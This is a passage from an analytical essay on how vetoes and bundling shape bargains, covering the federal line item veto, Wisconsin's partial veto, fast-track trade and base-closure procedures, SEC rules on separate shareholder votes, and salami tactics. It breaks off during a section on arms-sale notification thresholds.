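With an ordinary veto, a governor can choose only between the whole bill and the fallback. With an item veto that lets her strike any of ten separable parts, she can choose among 1,024 combinations, most of which the legislature might have rejected. Suppose legislators vote for a highway only because the bill pays for it with a toll. If the governor strikes the toll and keeps the highway, she gets a law that they would have refused. By breaking up the logroll, she gets around the legislators' own power to block a law by not passing it.

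### The Line Item Veto Act of 1996

Congress gave the president a version of this power in 1996. Within five days of signing a bill, not counting Sundays, the president could cancel three kinds of provision:

- any dollar amount of discretionary budget authority, which is the money that Congress provides through spending bills;
- any item of new direct spending, which is spending that other laws require, such as benefit payments;
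- any limited tax benefit, which is a tax break for a small number of beneficiaries.

The president could cancel a whole item but not reduce it. He had to determine that the cancellation would reduce the deficit without impairing essential government functions or harming the national interest. The cancellation took effect as soon as Congress received his message. Congress could reverse it by passing a disapproval bill, but he could veto that bill, so in practice saving an item against his wishes took a two-thirds vote in each house.

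Under the Act, therefore, any item in a signed bill lapsed if the president objected to it, unless two-thirds of each house voted to keep it. Previously, an item stayed in law unless Congress agreed to remove it. Bill Clinton used the power 82 times in 1997, on 11 laws. Congress restored 38 of the items, all military construction projects, by overriding his veto of a disapproval bill in February 1998.

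### *Clinton v. City of New York*

Some members of Congress had already challenged the Act, but in 1997 the Supreme Court dismissed their case because they had not shown a concrete enough injury. The next challengers had been harmed by Clinton's cancellation of two provisions. One let New York keep federal health subsidies despite its taxes on health care providers. The other gave a tax break to owners who sold food-processing companies to farmers' cooperatives, and a group of Idaho potato growers wanted to buy such a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Line Item Veto Act Unconstitutional* (1998) explains that the Court found both injuries concrete enough to give the challengers standing, the right to bring a case.

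The Court then struck down the Act by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens based his argument on the Presentment Clause, which requires Congress to present every bill it passes to the president, who may sign it or return it with his objections. Stevens pointed out that a president returns a whole bill before it becomes law, whereas Clinton had cancelled parts of two laws after signing them, which amounted to repealing those parts. The Constitution neither gives presidents the power to repeal laws nor expressly forbids it, but Stevens read the silence as a prohibition because the framers had settled the procedure for making laws after long debate. He also cited George Washington, who thought that a president must approve all of a bill "or reject it in toto".

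The government replied that Clinton had only used discretion Congress had given him. In 1892 the Court had let presidents suspend an exemption from import duties when other countries taxed American goods unfairly. Stevens found Clinton's case different because a president who suspended the exemption was responding to events after Congress had acted, had to do so once he found the foreign duties unfair, and was carrying out Congress's policy. Clinton had acted within days, on the same facts Congress had considered, and had replaced its judgement with his own.

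The government also argued that cancelling an item was no different in practice from declining to spend money, which Congress had often allowed. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court replied that none of the earlier statutes let a president change the text of a law. Justice Stevens concluded that giving the president this role would require a constitutional amendment.

Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed, adding that the separation of powers exists to protect citizens' liberty, so Congress's willingness to give the power away didn't settle the matter.

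Justice Antonin Scalia thought the potato growers had no standing, so he considered only New York's item, on which he dissented. In his view, Clinton had complied with the Presentment Clause because both houses had passed the bill and he had signed it. Scalia thought the proper question was whether Congress had delegated too much power, and he did not see "a dime's worth of difference" between letting a president cancel an item and letting him decide whether to spend money on it. Congress had done the latter since the country's founding, for example by providing "sums not exceeding" a certain amount. Justice Stephen Breyer, also dissenting, argued that Clinton had carried out the Line Item Veto Act, much as he would any law that gave him a choice, and had not repealed anything.

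Scalia and Breyer seem to be right about the practical effect on spending. If Congress put "up to" before every sum in a bill, the president would have almost the same power as under the Act. But legislators would have to grant that power in each bill, and could withhold it from a sum that was part of a bargain. The Act applied the power to later bills automatically unless Congress made an exception. Although the majority's distinction looks formal, it requires legislators to decide each time whether the president may undo their deal.

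### What remained possible

After the ruling, the administration released the money from every cancelled item except one. For that item, it asked Congress to rescind the $5.2 million in royalties that the government would lose by giving mineral rights to Montana.

A 1974 law still lets presidents ask Congress to cancel spending. The president can withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session but must release it if Congress hasn't agreed by then, so Congress can reject a request by ignoring it. Presidents can get round this with a pocket rescission, a request sent so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. Expedited rescission would force Congress to vote promptly on the president's list without amending it. It would be much weaker than the 1996 Act, because the money would stay available unless a majority in each house agreed to cancel it. The House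 passed bills to create expedited rescission in 2006 and 2012, but the Senate passed neither.

Even the existing rescission procedure can undo a logroll. The Senate can pass a rescission by simple majority, while the original spending bill usually needs 60 votes. In July 2025 Republicans used the procedure to cancel about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting at President Trump's request. A minority that votes for a spending bill in return for a programme can therefore lose the programme later, when the majority no longer needs its votes.

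Congress could also divide a finished bill into many small ones and send each to the president separately. The Senate approved such a plan in 1995, before Congress settled on cancellation. The plan would have met the objection that a president must accept or reject a whole bill, but not necessarily the objection that both houses must vote on the same text he signs.

### Wisconsin: writing law by deletion

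In most states with an item veto, the governor may strike or reduce sums of money. Wisconsin's governor can also strike words from the surrounding text of the bill. In 1911 the state's legislature began combining spending measures that it had previously passed separately. Two years later, Governor Francis McGovern complained that four-fifths of the session's nearly $25 million in spending had reached him in "blanket bills" of 50 to 100 items, too late to do anything but sign (Champagne, Duros and Kasper, *The Wisconsin Governor's Partial Veto*, 2019).

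In 1930 Wisconsin voters amended the state constitution to let governors approve spending bills "in whole or in part". Philip La Follette, who had campaigned against the change as a step towards dictatorship, was elected governor on the day it passed and became the first to use the new power.

An earlier draft used "items", and the drafting record contains no explanation for the change to "part" in the final text. In 1935 the state's supreme court ruled that a part was different from an item and let the governor strike any text in a spending bill, including text that didn't appropriate money, as long as a "complete, entire, and workable law" remained. The remaining law doesn't have to do what the legislature intended. In 1976 the court let a governor turn optional referendums on local tax increases into compulsory ones. Two years later it let a governor edit a scheme under which taxpayers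 could add $1 of their own to a campaign fund, so that the state had to pay the dollar instead.

Wisconsin governors used the partial veto sparingly until 1969, but Tommy Thompson made 457 partial vetoes in the 1991 budget bill alone. In the 1980s Anthony Earl and then Thompson struck single letters to form new words, a practice nicknamed the "Vanna White" veto after a game-show host who turns over letters. The court upheld it in 1988, and voters banned it in 1990. In 2005 Jim Doyle kept 20 words of a 752-word section to make a sentence that moved $427 million from the transportation fund to the general fund, to support schools. Ballotpedia reports that 70.6 per cent of voters approved the 2008 amendment, which stopped governors from joining parts of different sentences but, like the 1990 amendment, did not mention numbers.

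Wisconsin limits what school districts may collect per pupil from property taxes and general state aid, and a district needs a referendum to exceed the limit. In 2023 Governor Tony Evers, a Democrat, proposed raising the limit by $350 in the first year, $650 in the second and the rate of inflation after that. The Republican legislature instead passed an increase of $325 in each of two school years, 2023–24 and 2024–25. Evers struck some words and, from the second date, the "20" and the hyphen, so that the annual increases run from 2023 to 2425.

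A later legislature can still repeal this, so the 400 years matter less than the change in what happens when the legislature and governor disagree. Under the legislature's text, the yearly increase would have ended unless both agreed to renew it. Under Evers's text, it continues unless both agree to end it or two-thirds of each house override the governor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *‘400-Year Veto’ Fight Heads To Wisconsin Voters In November* (2026) reports that the Assembly, the lower house, passed a bill to end the increases from 2027–28. Evers could veto that bill to protect a policy that the legislature had never passed.

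The change also reduces how often districts need to hold referendums, which voters have become less willing to approve. WXPR's *Wisconsin school funding debate looms as referendum support declines* (2026) reports that 90 of 155 school referendums passed in 2026, the lowest rate since 2010.

### *LeMieux v. Evers* and the response

Two taxpayers sued, and in April 2025 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the veto by four votes to three in *LeMieux v. Evers*. The taxpayers didn't ask the court to overturn any earlier decision, which left them two narrow arguments.

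The taxpayers first argued that 402 years can't be "part" of two years. In 1995 the court had let a governor cross out $350,000 and write in $250,000 because the smaller sum was part of the larger. Three of the four majority justices replied that this reasoning applied only when a governor wrote in a new spending amount. The fourth, Rebecca Dallet, thought the taxpayers' reading conflicted with older cases, including one that let a governor make an optional referendum compulsory, even though a compulsory referendum isn't part of an optional one.

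The taxpayers also argued that the 1990 ban on forming new words by striking letters should cover digits, but the majority answered that digits are not letters.

In dissent, Justice Brian Hagedorn accused the court of treating a bill as "a set of alphanumeric ingredients". He objected that neither house had ever voted for a 402-year increase, much as Stevens had objected to the 1997 cancellations. That objection is harder to sustain in Wisconsin, where voters expressly gave the governor power to approve a bill in part. But it is a good reason to read "part" narrowly, because a governor who can assemble new policies from a bill's words no longer needs the legislature to agree to them. Dallet said she was open to reconsidering the older cases if somebody asked.

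The majority listed several ways for the legislature to respond, including drafting bills differently. Legislators had already tried this. They had created a literacy programme in one law, set aside $50 million for it under their budget committee's control in another, and opened accounts for it in a third bill that put $0 in them. Evers struck parts of the third bill. In June 2025 the court ruled unanimously that he could not, because the bill spent nothing and so was not a spending bill. McCarthy (2025), in *Developments in the Governor’s Partial Veto Authority*, concludes that the legislature can protect a new policy from the partial veto by funding it in a separate bill. The governor can still veto the whole policy bill, so he gets something like the separate bills that McGovern wanted. But legislators also gain, because their committee can hold the money back after he has signed the policy.

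In November 2026 voters approved another amendment, by 50.7 per cent to 49.3. It bars governors from using the partial veto to create or increase a tax or fee, or to authorise anyone else to do so. According to WXPR's *Two Republican constitutional amendments pass, one fails. Here's what that means* (2026), the amendment doesn't undo the 2023 veto. The incoming Democratic governor and legislature campaigned on increasing school funding, so they are unlikely to repeal the increase soon.

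Unlike the earlier amendments, which banned techniques, this one bans a purpose, so it applies unevenly. In 2017 Scott Walker, a Republican, used a partial veto to extend a one-year ban on school districts raising taxes for energy efficiency projects to 1,001 years. A governor could apparently still issue such a veto, because it prevents a tax increase.

### Why the total may not fall

Supporters of item vetoes usually promise lower spending. In 1990 the economists John Carter and David Schap questioned this in "Line-item veto, where is thy sting?" According to Brown, they modelled a bill covering two issues and concluded that an item veto does more than an ordinary veto only in "select settings", and then only slightly more.

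Brown accepts much of their model but disputes their guess that such settings are rare. He simulated random positions for the governor, the legislature and the status quo, running 100,000 trials for each number of issues from one to ten. The item veto never made a difference with one issue, but it helped the governor in 50.5 per cent of trials with two issues and 75.3 per cent with three.

| Issues in the bill | Governor's average gain from bargaining | Legislature's average gain |
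|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.4% larger with an item veto | 21.7% smaller |
| 3 | 68.8% larger | 30.4% smaller |
| 5 | 116.8% larger | 38.1% smaller |

When Brown drew the positions from estimates of the views of real members of Congress, the governor's gain with two issues was still 34 to 36 per cent larger. These gains were calculated from his model rather than observed. The simulated legislature combined issues at random, and Brown expects a real one to choose its bundles more cleverly, which would make an item veto more valuable. But he concedes that models like his may fit budgets poorly, because failing to agree on a budget can shut down a government. This limitation is serious because most states with an item veto allow it only on spending bills.

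Researchers studying actual state budgets have struggled to find a strong effect from the item veto. Comparing states in 1988, Douglas Holtz-Eakin found that it made little difference in the long run, though it could matter in particular political circumstances. Comparing states is difficult because few lack an item veto, and Brown suggests that the single-subject rules in most states may have some of the same effects. Governors also adjust their proposals in advance. Brown cites a 1998 study by Strauch which found that governors with an item veto propose systematically different budgets, so comparing a governor's proposal with the final law can miss the effect. Fox and Polborn's explanation is that cooperating parties pass the same bill with or without an item veto.

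A legislature that expects an item veto can also shift money within a budget without shrinking it. Suppose a state has $100 million to spend, and the legislature wants $60 million for schools and $40 million for rural roads. The governor would accept any amount for schools but at most $10 million for roads. Under an ordinary veto, she signs the legislature's version because refusing it would leave the state without a budget. Under an item veto, the legislature expects to lose the road money, so it sends her $90 million for schools and $10 million for roads. She strikes nothing and the total is still $100 million, so a researcher who counted vetoes or compared totals would find no effect, even though $30 million moved from roads to schools.

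Total spending could even rise, because a governor who can strike a legislator's favourite project can promise to spare it in return for a vote for her own. The political scientist Nolan McCarty's work on "presidential pork" (2000) discusses a related point. Executives also have constituencies they favour, so a stronger veto may change who receives local spending more than it changes the total.

Vetoing an item saves money only if the funding that would apply without it is lower, as La Follette found in 1931. The University of Wisconsin's existing funding would have continued at $5,981,326 over two years unless the legislature changed it. La Follette's budget cut that by $151,326, and the legislature restored $80,000. If he had vetoed the item to block the $80,000, the old funding would have returned, and the university would have received $71,326 more than the legislature had approved.

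## Yes-or-no votes on whole packages: trade agreements, base closures and shareholder ballots

An item veto lets the person whose consent is needed reject parts of a package, but some other procedures forbid any changes to it. Since 1974 the US Congress has voted on most free trade agreements without amendments, and it has closed military bases in lists that it could only reject as a whole. US securities regulators, by contrast, tell companies to give shareholders a separate vote on each matter.

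A closed vote, which allows no amendments, can help the people voting. Suppose a trade agreement has two terms. The first opens the partner country's market, so Congress gains 3 and the partner loses 1. The second opens the American market, so the partner gains 4 and Congress loses 2. If Congress could amend the agreement, it would strike the second term and keep the first. The partner would then lose 1 under the agreement, so it would withdraw, and Congress would gain nothing instead of 1. A partner that expected this might not negotiate at all.

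Now suppose a company's board wrote both terms and would adopt the first alone. If shareholders could strike the second, they would get the full 3, because no other party would walk away. The closed vote protects only the term shareholders dislike. Unlike the trade agreement, the board's package is not a bargain by the test for extortion used earlier.

### Fast-track trade authority

The US Constitution gives Congress power over tariffs and foreign trade, but presidents negotiate trade agreements. A 1934 law let them agree to tariff changes within set limits and put these into effect without a further vote. By the 1960s, negotiators were more concerned with other barriers, such as health standards and customs procedures, and removing them can require changing statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2024) explains that Congress responded in the Trade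 Act of 1974 by creating a procedure called fast track, now known as trade promotion authority.

Congress sets negotiating objectives in advance, and only an agreement that makes progress towards them qualifies. The president must notify and consult Congress before, during and after the talks. He then submits an implementing bill, which makes the changes to US law that the agreement needs. Somebody must introduce the bill, committees lose control of it after a fixed time, and the rules limit debate. Neither house can amend the bill, and each decides by simple majority. The House has 60 legislative days to act and the Senate has 30 more.

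Congress therefore gives up its power to rewrite the finished agreement in return for an early say in it. Committees can also hold a "mock markup", in which they amend an unofficial draft of the bill, though the president may ignore the result. Congress can take the bill off the fast track if the president has consulted too little or made too little progress on the objectives.

This early influence is uneven. In the last major use of the procedure, for the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, Congress pressed the administration to renegotiate some chapters, and the final text differed substantially from the first version released. But Congress did not receive the new text before the bill was introduced, and its committees held no mock markup. Members with enough leverage to reopen the talks got changes, while the others had to vote on a finished text.

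Congress has approved every agreement presidents have submitted under these procedures. As with any veto, that record alone doesn't show how much influence Congress has had.

### What else goes into the implementing bill

The US bill that implements a trade agreement can contain provisions the foreign partner never asked for. The 1994 bill for the Uruguay Round, the agreement that created the World Trade Organization, also tightened the funding rules for company pension plans. Drafters could connect the pension changes to the agreement because they helped make up for lost tariff revenue, but no foreign government would have withdrawn if Congress had struck the changes.

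The 2015 version of fast track allows only changes to US law that are "strictly necessary or appropriate" to implement the agreement. The Congressional Research Service reports continuing concern about how to interpret this phrase. The problem seems to be the word "or", which lets in provisions that are appropriate but not necessary. The British definition of a money bill is much tighter because it includes the word "only".

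The argument for a closed vote does not apply to these side provisions. Congress could keep its promise to the trading partner by forbidding amendments only to the provisions the agreement requires. Someone would have to decide which provisions those are, but the Senate parliamentarian already makes harder judgements under the Byrd rule.

Terms the president wanted for domestic reasons are harder to deal with when they are inside the agreement itself. He could ask a friendly partner to demand one, which would make it look like a US concession. Some critics already worry that writing current US policy into trade agreements makes that policy harder for later Congresses to change. Legislators can read the agreement, but they usually can't tell from it which terms the other side would have given up.

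### Stopping the clock on Colombia

President George W. Bush sent Congress a trade agreement with Colombia in April 2008. Democrats, who controlled the House, objected to the killing of trade unionists there and accused Bush of breaking the protocol for fast-track deals. Two days after receiving the agreement, the House voted 224 to 195 (Washington Times, 2008) to adopt *H. Res. 1092* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2008), which exempted this bill alone from two paragraphs of the Trade Act.

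The House could do this because the Trade Act recognises that either house has the right to change its own rules at any time. Democrats on the House Ways and Means Committee quoted that passage in their defence. Fast track is therefore a promise to foreign governments, and a majority in either chamber can withdraw it. The Washington Post reported that Speaker Nancy Pelosi believed the agreement would lose if the House voted then.

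According to ProPublica's *H.RES.1092*, the resolution removed the bill's automatic release from committee, the deadline for a final vote and the special priority of a motion to take the bill up. Members still couldn't amend what Colombia had agreed to, but they regained control over when to vote on it. Congress approved the agreement in October 2011, after the Obama administration had negotiated a separate plan with Colombia to protect workers. Colombia had to wait more than three years, but nobody had to reopen the text.

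The case suggests that only the ban on amendments stops a bargain from unravelling, while the deadline stops a majority, or the leaders who control its agenda, from holding the agreement back until they get something else. A legislature that trusted the negotiator less could keep the ban and drop the deadline.

### Trade deals without a vote

The last authorisation expired on 1 July 2021, and Congress had not renewed it by September 2025. According to the 2026 entry in PolicyRisk, an unsigned online reference guide, neither the Biden nor the Trump administration had sought renewal. A president can still negotiate a trade agreement and ask Congress to approve it, but Congress could then amend the bill, and a minority in the Senate could block it.

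Presidents have instead made more agreements that they do not submit to Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2024) calls these "hybrid" agreements because it is unclear how much they rest on the president's own constitutional powers and how much on powers that Congress has delegated. They can't change statutes, which limits what they cover. When the Biden administration reached such an agreement with Taiwan, Congress passed a law in 2023 that approved it after the fact and imposed new duties to consult.

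This weakens the usual objection to fast track, which compares a yes-or-no vote with ordinary legislative debate. If the president's alternative is a narrower deal with no vote at all, a yes-or-no vote gives Congress more control. The comparison depends on how much presidents can do alone under the statutes in which Congress delegated its tariff powers.

### Base closures: making inaction mean yes

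Closing a military base saves money nationally but badly hurts one district. After Congress imposed studies and notice requirements in 1977, the Pentagon closed no major base for about a decade.

Majority voting can keep bases open even when closing them would benefit the country as a whole. Suppose there are ten districts and six have a base that the Pentagon no longer needs. Closing one base saves each of the ten districts 1 and costs the host district 9, so the country gains 1 overall. Each closure would pass nine to one if it were voted on alone. But if all six bases close, each host saves 6, loses 9 and ends up 3 worse off. The six hosts are a majority, so they can keep every base open by agreeing to vote against every closure, even though closing all six would leave the ten districts 6 better off in total.

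Congress used a different procedure to avoid its own logrolling over base closures. The Pentagon proposes a list, and an independent commission reviews it and may change it. The president can accept the commission's list as a whole or send it back with objections. If he rejects the revised list, the round ends and the bases stay open. If he accepts, the closures go ahead unless Congress enacts a joint resolution rejecting the entire list within 45 days, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon must then start the closures within two years and finish them within six.

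The president has just approved the list and can veto that resolution, so opponents need two-thirds of each house to override a veto, as they did under the Line Item Veto Act. In the example, they have six votes out of ten and need seven, so the bases close.

| | Ordinary bill | Fast-track bill | Base closure list |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Congress does nothing | The law stays the same | The law stays the same, though the timetable is meant to force a vote | The bases close |
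| Votes that supporters need | A majority in the House and usually 60 in the Senate | A simple majority in each house | Just over one-third of one house, if the president vetoes a rejection |
| Can members strike one part? | Yes | No | No |

If the president rejects the list, no bases close, but if he approves it, every base on it closes unless Congress acts to stop the closures. Leaders can't bury a resolution to reject the list, because the Armed Services Committees face deadlines and the resolution can be taken from a committee that doesn't act, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October 2005 a House resolution to reject that year's list failed by 85 to 324. Members from the affected districts could vote against the closures without stopping them, which may be part of the procedure's appeal.

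Amending the base closure list would unravel a bargain among members of Congress, rather than one with a foreign partner. Each host district gives up the chance to save its own base because the others do too. If one base came off the list, the other five hosts would want the same.

With the fallback reversed, though, the outcome depends mostly on who writes the list. Suppose each closure saved every district only 0.5. Closing all six bases would leave each host district 6 worse off and each of the other four 3 better off, a total loss of 24. The six hosts would still be one vote short of blocking the list. A president who could write the list alone could punish his opponents' districts, and an independent commission makes that harder. In 2005 the commission removed several large installations from the Pentagon's list, including a submarine base in Connecticut.

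Presidents have also accepted a whole package while planning to limit the effect of parts of it. In 1995 Bill Clinton approved a list of base closures that included two large air force maintenance depots, in California and Texas, but planned to have private contractors keep the work there. Many members of Congress thought he was protecting jobs in two states that mattered for his re-election, and their resentment helped to delay the next round of closures.

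Congress has kept a real veto because no round can begin until it passes a law authorising one, and it does so before anybody knows which bases will be on the list. The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Consideration of a BRAC Commission Report* counts five rounds, in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. A single 1990 law authorised the middle three. The Pentagon asked for another round in 2015, and Congress refused. Because members agreed to the method before they knew how their own districts would fare, it is hard to call the procedure a circumvention, even in the case of members who later lost a base and would have refused the list.

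### Why shareholders get separate votes

Shareholders of a public company must approve any change to its charter, which sets out the company's basic rules and the shareholders' rights. Most vote by proxy, on a form the company sends before the annual meeting. The board writes the proposals, and shareholders can accept or reject them but not amend them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, adopted two rules against bundling in 1992. Rule 14a-4(a)(3) requires the proxy form to identify "each separate matter", whether or not it depends on the approval of other matters. Rule 14a-4(b)(1) requires a box for each matter so that shareholders can approve, disapprove or abstain. The SEC reasoned that shareholders should not have to approve something they would have rejected alone, and that they should be able to tell the board what they think of each matter.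 The second reason applies even if the package would pass whether or not it was split.

The rules don't define a "separate matter". The leading early case, *Koppel v. 4987 Corp.*, began in 1996, when an investor in a New York property venture complained that its managers had combined three proposals into one item. In 1999 a federal appeals court let investors sue under the rules. It treated whether proposals were separate as a question of fact, to be decided by looking at the company's documents and taking into account that the SEC seemed to prefer more voting items to fewer. The SEC had told the court that it relied on private suits because it had few staff to enforce the rules.

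### Greenlight against Apple

In 2013 Apple asked its shareholders to approve four changes to its articles of incorporation in one vote. The first would make it easier to adopt majority voting for directors, which shareholders had already endorsed. The second would remove the board's "blank check" power, which let it issue preferred stock (shares with greater rights than common stock) without shareholder approval. The third would give the common stock a tiny nominal value, reducing state fees, and the fourth would delete obsolete text.

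Greenlight, a hedge fund group with 1.3 million Apple shares, supported at least two of the changes but opposed the second. Its head, David Einhorn, wanted Apple to use the blank check power to issue a new kind of preferred share to its investors. Apple refused to split the proposal, and Greenlight sued. In *Greenlight Capital, L.P. et al v. Apple, Inc* (2013), Richard Sullivan, a federal judge in New York, barred Apple from counting the votes or acting on them.

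Apple defended its package much as legislators defend broad bills. It argued that shareholders faced a single question, whether to amend the articles. Sullivan answered that under this reading the rules would forbid almost nothing. Apple also argued that the other changes were technical, so shareholders could simply vote on the blank check power. But it had argued elsewhere that the majority-voting change was needed to comply with state law and that delay would cost shareholders money in fees. By Apple's own account, then, shareholders who opposed the change to the blank check power could vote against it only by giving up something valuable.

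Apple's best argument was that all four changes favoured shareholders. Critics had long called the blank check power a defence against takeovers, and removing it does take power from the board, so this was a poor example of managers protecting themselves. Sullivan replied that it was up to shareholders to decide what favoured them. He saw the harm in the vote itself, because Greenlight would have to cast a ballot that misrepresented its views, whether the package passed or failed.

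Greenlight could not easily have reversed the change later either, because Apple's bylaws counted unvoted shares as votes against an amendment. The same rule would have made the blank check power hard to remove in the first place.

According to Law360 (2013), Apple withdrew the proposal and Einhorn dropped his suit. In 2014 Apple put the main changes to shareholders separately, and they approved them. Shareholders still voted to end the blank check power, but the separate votes gave the board a clear mandate to abolish it, which the single vote could not have done.

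### What counts as one matter

A year after the ruling, SEC staff tried to clarify which matters companies may combine in one vote. Their guidance, *Exchange Act Rule 14a-4(a)(3)* (2014), allows a single vote on matters that are "inextricably intertwined". Its example is a company that persuades holders of its preferred stock to accept a lower dividend in return for a later maturity date. Each change depends on the other, so approving only one would make no sense.

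The staff do not treat two matters as intertwined merely because the company negotiated them together with a third party, or because one side considers a term essential to the deal. This is stricter than the argument for fast track, which allows any term the trading partner insists on into the package. The strictness may be justified, because managers can easily find a counterparty willing to insist on a term.

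The SEC staff are more lenient on smaller changes than Sullivan was. He doubted that a company could group technical matters with a single important one, because the technical matters might still sway the vote. The staff's guidance normally permits this, unless managers have reason to think that shareholders would want to vote separately on one of the technical matters. It also lets companies put several important changes to a share-based pay plan into one vote. The 2014 text of the guidance was still on the SEC's website in February 2026. In November 2025 the staff stopped giving a view on most company requests to leave investors' proposals off the ballot, but this did not affect the grouping of management's own proposals.

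### How often companies bundle

Cox, Ferri and colleagues (2015), in *Quieting the Shareholders' Voice*, examined ten years of management proposals to change charters or bylaws. How much bundling they found depends on the definition:

- Any proposal with more than one substantively different item counts as bundled under the broadest definition, which covers 28.8 per cent of the sample.
- Two intermediate definitions require at least one important item, or at least two.
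- The narrowest requires an important item that reduces shareholders' rights. The lowest of the four rates was 6.2 per cent.

The draft gives the sample as 1,349 proposals in one place and more than 1,500 in another, so the percentages are more useful than any count derived from them. They cover a range of practices, from bundles of two harmless changes that simply shorten the ballot to the narrowest group, which is most like the board's package in the opening example.

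Cox and colleagues argue that the courts have enforced the rules more faithfully than the SEC, whose later guidance undercut them. They also criticise the two main proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, which recommend how large investors should vote. The advisers judge bundles case by case, weighing whether the package as a whole helps or harms shareholders. A board can therefore pass that test by combining a change worth 3 to shareholders with one worth −2. To discourage such bundling, an adviser would have to recommend rejecting some packages that leave shareholders better off, and its clients would forgo those gains in the meantime.

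### Mergers, where there really is another party

Mergers are harder to classify because the company does have a partner that could walk away. Bebchuk and Kamar (2010), in *Bundling and Entrenchment*, studied staggered boards in 393 mergers of public companies between 1995 and 2007. On a staggered board, typically only a third of the directors stand for election each year, so a hostile bidder usually needs two annual meetings to win control. Shareholders generally opposed staggered boards in those years, so a board that asked for one directly would probably have lost the vote.

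Merger planners often got a staggered board anyway. When only one of the merging companies had a staggered board and one of them survived as the combined firm, the survivor was more likely to be the company with the staggered board. When the parties formed a new company instead, it was more likely to have a staggered board than the merging companies had been. Shareholders who wanted the merger had to accept the board structure with it.

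The pattern fits Bebchuk and Kamar's claim that managers use mergers to entrench themselves, but it doesn't prove intent in any particular deal. Companies with staggered boards may differ in other ways that make them the natural choice for the surviving company. The inference that shareholders would have rejected the provision on its own also rests on how they voted elsewhere. Still, the other company has little obvious reason to demand that its partner's directors be difficult to remove. If both sets of managers like the provision, neither has a reason to bargain it away.

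The SEC staff's guidance on mergers, *Exchange Act Rule 14a-4(a)(3)* (2015), now requires a separate vote on such provisions. If an important change to the acquiring company's charter would need its shareholders' approval, the company must list that change separately from the merger. The company being bought must do the same when its shareholders will receive the acquirer's shares, since the change affects what they are getting. *SEC Guidance on Unbundling in M&A Context* (O'Keefe, 2015), a lawyer's note for practitioners, explains how the guidance affects both sides of a deal.

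However, the parties can still make the merger conditional on every vote passing, provided they disclose the condition, so separate votes alone don't remove their leverage. If the merger is worth 3 to shareholders and the staggered board −2, a shareholder who votes against the staggered board still risks losing the merger.

Separate votes make it easier for shareholders to challenge a condition that ties a merger to a staggered board. If a single vote on both failed, managers would not know whether shareholders disliked the price or the board. With separate votes, they might see the merger pass by a wide margin and the staggered board fail. If the other company never cared about the staggered board, the two companies can drop the condition and go ahead. Managers who refuse would have to explain to shareholders why they gave up a merger to keep the condition.

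## Splitting a change into steps too small to veto

Separate votes protect shareholders against bundles, but a proposer can also gain by splitting a change into parts. In threshold splitting, he keeps each part below the size that needs consent. A gradual series can work without a formal threshold. The veto holder can object to every step, but each one harms her too little to be worth an objection.

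Splitting a change to avoid a veto can look like ordinary incremental policy. The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended small steps in 1959, partly because officials who change a policy a little at a time can see what goes wrong and correct it. An incremental reformer leaves the later steps open and has no reason to hide their combined effect. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the proposer would have taken the first step knowing that he could never take the next. A council would straighten one dangerous bend even if it could never straighten another, but it would build the middle section of a bypass, joined to no road at either end, only if it had already decided to build the rest.

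### Salami tactics

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, Schelling illustrates the method with a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. He starts to wade, and when he goes deeper he argues that it averages out because he keeps coming back. Before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

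Schelling argues that most commitments are vague in their details. No government goes to war because a few drunken soldiers wander over its border, so its promise to defend the border doesn't cover the smallest intrusions, and nobody knows exactly how large an intrusion must be before it does. An opponent can test the limit with a small trespass, which he calls an accident if he meets resistance. If he meets none, he has a precedent and can go a little further.

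*Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand without starting major wars, traces the name to the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the 1940s to have cut away his rivals like slices of salami. In the paper's model, a state seizes a small advantage and its rival decides whether to retaliate. The rival gives way when it would lose more by retaliating than it expects to save in present and future influence. Its expectations about later seizures therefore matter as much as the current one, which gives the expanding state a reason to describe its aims as limited or to blame an intrusion on private citizens.

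### Why no single objection pays

Suppose a veto holder loses 10 units of time, money or goodwill whenever she objects to a step, and 4 units whenever she lets one pass. She loses less by letting any single step pass, but if she does so for all 25 steps, she loses 100 units.

If one objection ends the series, a veto holder who foresees it should refuse the first step, because she loses 10 by objecting and avoids a loss of 100. Objecting would still be worthwhile as late as the 23rd step, when she would lose 12 from the three remaining steps.

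But an objection may stop only the current step, leaving the proposer free to try the next. Blocking all 25 would then cost her 250, which is worse than losing 100. She could threaten to do it anyway and hope that he gives up after a refusal or two. If both sides know there are 25 steps, though, she has no reason to block the last one, since there are no later steps to deter. He will expect to get the 25th step whatever she does about the 24th, so she has no reason to block the 24th either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Game theorists call this the chain-store paradox, after a 1978 paper by Reinhard Selten about a chain of shops that faces one new competitor after another.

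Her threat is more credible if a refusal sets a precedent that covers the later steps, or if objecting costs her less than 4, perhaps because she has staff whose job is to object. If the series has no known end and the proposer can't tell how much she minds the cost of objecting, early refusals may also persuade him that she will keep refusing. Schelling similarly suggests that a country that can't earn a reputation for enforcing every detail of its commitments may do well to earn one for being "occasionally unreasonable", because its opponent can then never be sure that a small trespass is safe.

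Usually she doesn't know whether a step belongs to a series. Suppose again that one objection would end the series. If she objects at once, she loses 10. If she lets the first step pass and objects only if a second follows, she loses 4 for certain and another 10 if it does. On average she loses less by waiting, unless she thinks the chance of a second step is above 60 per cent. So it's often right to let the first step pass, and "refuse the first step" is too strict as general advice. But she may repeat this reasoning at each later step, believing each time that it is the last.

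An aggregation rule is a legal rule that counts related steps as one when testing them against a threshold, and it can do what her threat can't. If the rule also let a single objection undo every step so far, objecting would be worthwhile for her at the third step, when the total reaches 12.

### Arms sales to Israel

US arms export law applies its notification threshold to each sale separately. The president must notify Congress of a sale above a certain value, which for Israel in 2023 and 2024 was $25 million for major defence equipment and $100 million for other arms and services. The sale can't go ahead for 15 days, during which Congress can pass a resolution against it. The president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never stopped a sale this way, so notification mostly leads to public argument and some delay.

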